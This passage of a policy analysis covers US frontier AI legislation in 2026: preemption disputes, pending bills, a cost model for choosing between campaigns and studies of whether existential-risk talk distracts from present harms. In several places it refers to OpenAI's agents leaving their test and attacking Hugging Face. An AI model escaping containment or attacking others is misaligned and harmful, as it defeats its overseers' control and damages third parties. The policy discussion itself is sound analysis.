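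Preemption is hardest to avoid in a frontier bill. If Congress sets national safety duties for a dozen companies, the companies will want these to replace the state duties in California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Some safety advocates and Democrats disliked the bill because they didn't want to trade existing laws for a weaker federal one. Part of the Senate proposal would also have blocked state laws on certain AI risks. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

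In November, Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, proposed that it preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could still pass stricter laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him.

A dispute about which level of government should regulate can stop a bill even when its supporters agree that the risk is serious. The frontier AI bills ran into this problem, as did the bills on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Congress avoided it with the TAKE IT DOWN Act because the Act left state laws alone and nobody influential wanted it to override them. Some of the failure in Congress therefore has nothing to do with how abstract the risks are.

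### Where things stood in December 2026

In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

The exit poll combined AI with data centres, which makes it hard to interpret. Many people dislike data centres because of the effect on their own electricity bills, which is a concrete harm. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. An AP-NORC poll in September is better evidence of more general concern, since 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but a person could think that because of jobs, schools or the number of chatbots.

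The Senate's priorities also suggest that electricity costs are easier to legislate on than catastrophes. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would direct regulators to protect households from the cost of powering data centres. The bill would also change the federal permitting process, which presumably attracted some of the votes.

By early December, the main federal measures on frontier AI had got this far:

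| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside review; allow emergency suspensions | In a House committee, with its sponsors divided over changes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a way to shut systems down; let Homeland Security order it | In a House committee |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's proposal | Require reasonable precautions; allow government testing | No agreed bill |
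| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Introduced in both chambers |
| White House accord | Have auditors assess safety | Signed, but voluntary |

None of the bills had become law or received a vote of the full House or Senate. Obernolte had split the rest of his June draft into 11 less controversial bills, on topics such as research funding, which a House committee approved in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of these 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. So Congress was also slow with the parts of the package that had little to do with catastrophe.

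Lieu wanted a vote on his bill before the old Congress ended in January. Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Democrats had not yet agreed on which ideas to put into a final bill or whether to create a special committee for AI.

The new majorities will not be enough. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber (290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes). Democrats would then need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, most of whom would be reluctant to defy him. Thune told Axios in September that the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is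 willing to listen on AI guardrails*). If he is right, it may be easier to persuade Trump to sign a bill than to persuade enough Republicans to override a veto.

### How much the attack changed

The attack helped produce bills and a good deal of publicity, but not a quick federal law. It also helped lead to a new House group on AI safety, formed in November with more than two dozen members from both parties. The group plans to investigate future incidents and brief Congress.

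Whether the attack on Hugging Face will eventually lead to a law is much less clear. Congress passed the 1938 drug law about eight months after the first deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law about nineteen months after Berry's classmate made the pictures. Less than five months had passed since the attack, and Congress had spent several weeks of that time away campaigning.

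Nobody can separate the effect of the attack from the effects of Coxon's resignation, the executives' warnings and the election, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their test. The closest comparison is the three state laws, which legislators passed before the attack. These suggest that the party in power and the strength of the duties mattered more than an incident did.

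The attack was also mild compared with the disasters that have changed laws in the past. It physically hurt nobody, so politicians had no grieving parents to call before a committee, and most voters had presumably never heard of the victim. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, complained to Broadband Breakfast that Congress was waiting for documented harm before acting, as it had with social media. By September there had been a documented attack on a real company, so Congress may not act until the harm is much worse.

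## Choosing between large risks and tractable ones

People who want better AI law have limited time and money, so they have to choose which risks to work on. If they work on a harm that law already handles fairly well, such as fraud, they leave the largest risks alone, but if they work on the largest risks, they might achieve nothing. The choice depends partly on tractability, which is how much a given amount of effort would reduce a problem.

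### A simple model

A rough way to compare two campaigns is:

value of effort = expected loss × gain in the chance of enactment × share of the loss the rule prevents

The expected loss is the average yearly harm without the rule. The gain in the chance of enactment is how much the campaign raises the probability that the rule passes. Unlike the break-even calculation, this one is for deciding which of the two rules deserves the effort, assuming both are worth their costs.

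Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-assisted fraud costs $10 billion a year. A campaign would raise the chance of a fraud law by 20 percentage points, and the law would prevent 30% of the fraud. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe costing $20 trillion has a 1% chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of $200 billion. The same effort would raise the chance of a law on frontier AI by only 2 percentage points, and that law would remove 10% of the risk.

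| | Expected loss per year | Gain in chance of enactment | Share prevented | Value of effort per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud law | $10 billion | 20% | 30% | $0.6 billion |
| Frontier law | $200 billion | 2% | 10% | $0.4 billion |
| Frontier law after a serious incident | $200 billion | 10% | 10% | $2.0 billion |

The campaigner should choose the fraud law at first, even though the expected loss from the catastrophe is twenty times as large. If an incident makes legislators more receptive, the frontier law becomes the better choice by a wide margin.

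She might also start on the frontier law now, in case an incident happens later. If this early work would be as useful as work done after an incident, the frontier law is the better choice when the chance of an incident during the campaign is above one in eight. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had this kind of head start when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But their bill has not become law, and it may be optimistic to assume that an incident would raise her chance of success from 2% to 10%.

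Effort also has diminishing returns. If a second campaign for the fraud law would add only 10 points, it would be worth $0.3 billion, less than a first campaign for the frontier law. A movement with enough people for two campaigns should then run one for each law.

### Which numbers anyone can estimate

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the answer, and the most uncertain inputs widen the range of possible answers the most. If investigators know the fraud losses to within 20%, the fraud campaign is worth between $0.48 billion and $0.72 billion. If the yearly chance of catastrophe could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, the frontier campaign is worth between $0.04 billion and $4 billion.

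The gain in the chance of enactment is hard to estimate for either law. In the example, the frontier law becomes the better choice if its gain is above 3 points instead of 2, and no campaigner could tell those apart in advance. Past success rates help less than they seem to, because they don't measure how much difference extra effort makes. Some easy laws are a poor use of effort because they will pass anyway. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act nearly unanimously, so one more lobbyist in the final week would have changed almost nothing.

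Officials can measure the share of fraud that a law prevents, but for a catastrophe they have to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 10% estimate of catastrophe within five years, surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. Over three rounds, the experts could see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. They gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody added safeguards.

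The experts' average estimate for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%. It was still above 10% if companies and governments adopted "pragmatic mitigations", so the experts thought these mitigations together would remove at most about half of this risk. A single law would presumably remove less. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated against real frequencies.

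Four other risks stayed above 10% with mitigations: weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The last two are already happening to some extent, so someone who wants to work on the largest risks may not have to choose an abstract one.

### The argument that catastrophe distracts

The model treats the two campaigns as independent, but many critics think that talk of catastrophe makes present harms harder to deal with. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." (An existential risk is usually a risk of human extinction.) According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also said such fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

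*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today. According to this argument, the distraction occurs because such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

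They doubt most of the first step. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, where they usually downplay risks. They also note that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Uuk is not neutral, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Anyone can check which bills the governor signed, but it is harder to know which ones the governor would have signed if nobody had mentioned catastrophic risk.

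Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, but someone worried about extinction might think this would do nothing to prevent it.

### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total:

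| | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 3,000 in the US | Whether AI could cause each outcome |
| Study 2 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | How likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter |
| Study 3 | 4,800 in the US | All three |

Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with short summaries about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

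The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group in the third study, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One result does point towards distraction. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third study found a small increase instead, which could easily be chance. By a rough calculation from its published figures, the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so the third study gives little support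 to the earlier drop.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make the public stop worrying about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage. Ratings are also an odd measure of distraction, because a participant can give every risk a ten, but a Senate committee can't spend the same week on two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made a more cautious claim than the study's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

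### What legislators pay attention to

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) provides some descriptive evidence about legislators by comparing academic papers on AI risk with the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one.

| Risk | Share of academic papers that mention it | Share of state reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 48% | 0% |
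| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| AI working less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |

None of these committees mentioned runaway AI, so fear of it was not why they neglected present harms, if they did. The promised benefits of AI look like a bigger distraction. Eleven of the reports gave economic growth as a motive, and they generally discussed benefits in more depth than risks. But counting mentions is a crude way to measure attention, and many of the committees had a mandate to study how their own state could use AI. Congress might be different, especially since the warnings of September 2026.

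Hearings are a closer measure of how legislators spend their time. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. One was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so present harms got a good share of the time. Leach's main criticism is that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and made some kinds of regulation sound infeasible or even anti-American. Such industry influence could weaken laws on either kind of risk.

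None of this rules out distraction inside a legislature. Researchers could test for it properly by tracking how committees and their staff divide their time before and after a surge of interest in catastrophic risks, and comparing them with similar committees where interest did not surge.

### The argument that the two help each other

Arbel and colleagues think the dispute rests on a mistake, because concern about one kind of AI risk need not reduce concern about the other. In their view, a law about present harms makes it easier to respond to new dangers, since legislators can amend it instead of starting again. They also think fear of catastrophe brings attention and money to AI regulation, and may win over people who would never have supported a law about discrimination or privacy.

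They compare this with climate change, where people who experience its present effects are more likely to change their minds about it. The analogy is plausible, but it is about public opinion and doesn't show that passing one AI law makes a second more likely.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that concern about concrete harms mostly helps efforts against extinction risk, rather than the reverse. They say messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how the danger relates to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people, though concern in a survey is not the same as political action. Both views could be right about different audiences. The warnings of September 2026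 clearly affected Washington, where politicians have staff who can read a long argument about AI.

Present harms might also make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage from today's AI could worsen other threats to humanity. For instance, misinformation could make it harder to respond to a pandemic. The paper proposes mechanisms but does not estimate the size of the effect.

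### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

People who disagree about which harms matter most can still support the same rule. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. Such an agreement suits cases where a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem can't wait. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example, since its supporters did not share a theory of why people have rights.

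Stix and Maas suggest that the two camps could cooperate on military AI, disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others might misuse. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), Tokson, Arbel and Lin add red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal that a model gives insulting answers and that it gives dangerous information about weapons.

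| Rule | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows how often AI contributes to fraud or bad decisions | Gives warning of near misses, such as a model getting out of a test |
| Independent audits | Can check for bias | Can check safeguards and dangerous abilities |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets employees report harms the company hides | Lets them report dangers nobody outside can see |
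| Ban on faked intimate images | Direct | None |
| Bias audits of hiring software | Direct | Very little |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Little | Keeps powerful models from criminals and hostile states |
| Speed limit on AI that builds its successors | Little | Direct |

Shared rules can have a high expected value in the model even if they prevent only a little of each harm. Suppose a reporting law would prevent 5% of the fraud and 2% of the catastrophic risk, and a campaign would raise its chance of passing by 15 points. The campaign is worth 0.15 × (0.05 × $10 billion + 0.02 × $200 billion), or about $0.68 billion a year. That is slightly more than campaigning for the fraud law is worth, and well above the value of campaigning for the frontier law before an incident. But nearly nine-tenths of the value comes from the 2% reduction in catastrophic risk, which is a guess. If the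 reports did nothing to prevent a catastrophe, the campaign would be worth only $0.08 billion a year.

The law's wording also has to cover both kinds of harm. California's frontier law requires incident reports, but its definition of an incident leaves out ordinary fraud and discrimination. An auditor who can compare hiring rates for men and women may not know how to test whether a model can break into a power grid. A law that covered both kinds of harm would apply to more companies and more conduct, and broad AI bills have had difficulty passing. A coalition may therefore gain opponents as well as supporters.

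Some rules help with one problem and make another worse. If AI companies monitor users for signs of a planned biological attack, those users lose some privacy. Tokson and colleagues count it as an advantage that some laws might deter open-source AI, which is hard to regulate. People who worry that a few large companies have too much power might consider that a serious drawback.

Stix and Maas offer three historical cases as evidence that cooperation works. Scientists who agreed with each other helped bring about rules on recombinant DNA and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, while a public feud hurt the nanotechnology community's chance to influence policy. Three hand-picked cases can't establish much, and the rules on recombinant DNA never became federal law.

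Stix and Maas acknowledge that this kind of agreement can break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. They also warn that it can cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result, in their view, would be agreement on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", with no rule attached.

### Do easy laws make harder ones less likely?

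Some people who worry about catastrophe fear the opposite of what the *Nature* editorial fears. They worry that a legislature that has banned deepfakes or required a safety plan might feel it has dealt with AI and move on. Companies that have paid to comply with a weak law might then defend it against a stronger one. Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, because money and habit later make the early choices hard to reverse. Stix and Maas likewise warn that the early framing of AI policy could lock in much of what follows.

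Supporters of easy laws usually reply that officials who enforce simple rules learn how AI companies work and are then ready for harder problems.

So far, little evidence suggests that passing easy AI laws uses up the political will for harder ones. California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risk a year after signing bills on deepfakes. Cruz and Klobuchar turned to frontier models after the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Their talks failed, but there were plenty of reasons for that other than the earlier law.

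The evidence on lock-in is more mixed. New York's frontier law ended up close to California's, so a modest first law probably did weaken a stronger one. But Illinois went further than California, whose governor now wants stricter rules. Federal law could lock in a weak standard much more firmly if Congress set a maximum that states couldn't exceed, rather than a minimum.

As for capacity, Migineishvili and colleagues cite research by Parinandi and others, who found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have helped, but states that already wanted to regulate were presumably also more likely to set one up. Several committee reports mainly recommended more study or another committee, and Vermont's advised against new AI regulations for now. Regulators also won't learn much from a rule they hardly enforce, as with New York City's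 hiring law.

American drug law partly supports both sides. The weak 1906 statute lasted 32 years, but it created work for the federal inspectors and chemists who tracked down the poisonous elixir in 1937.
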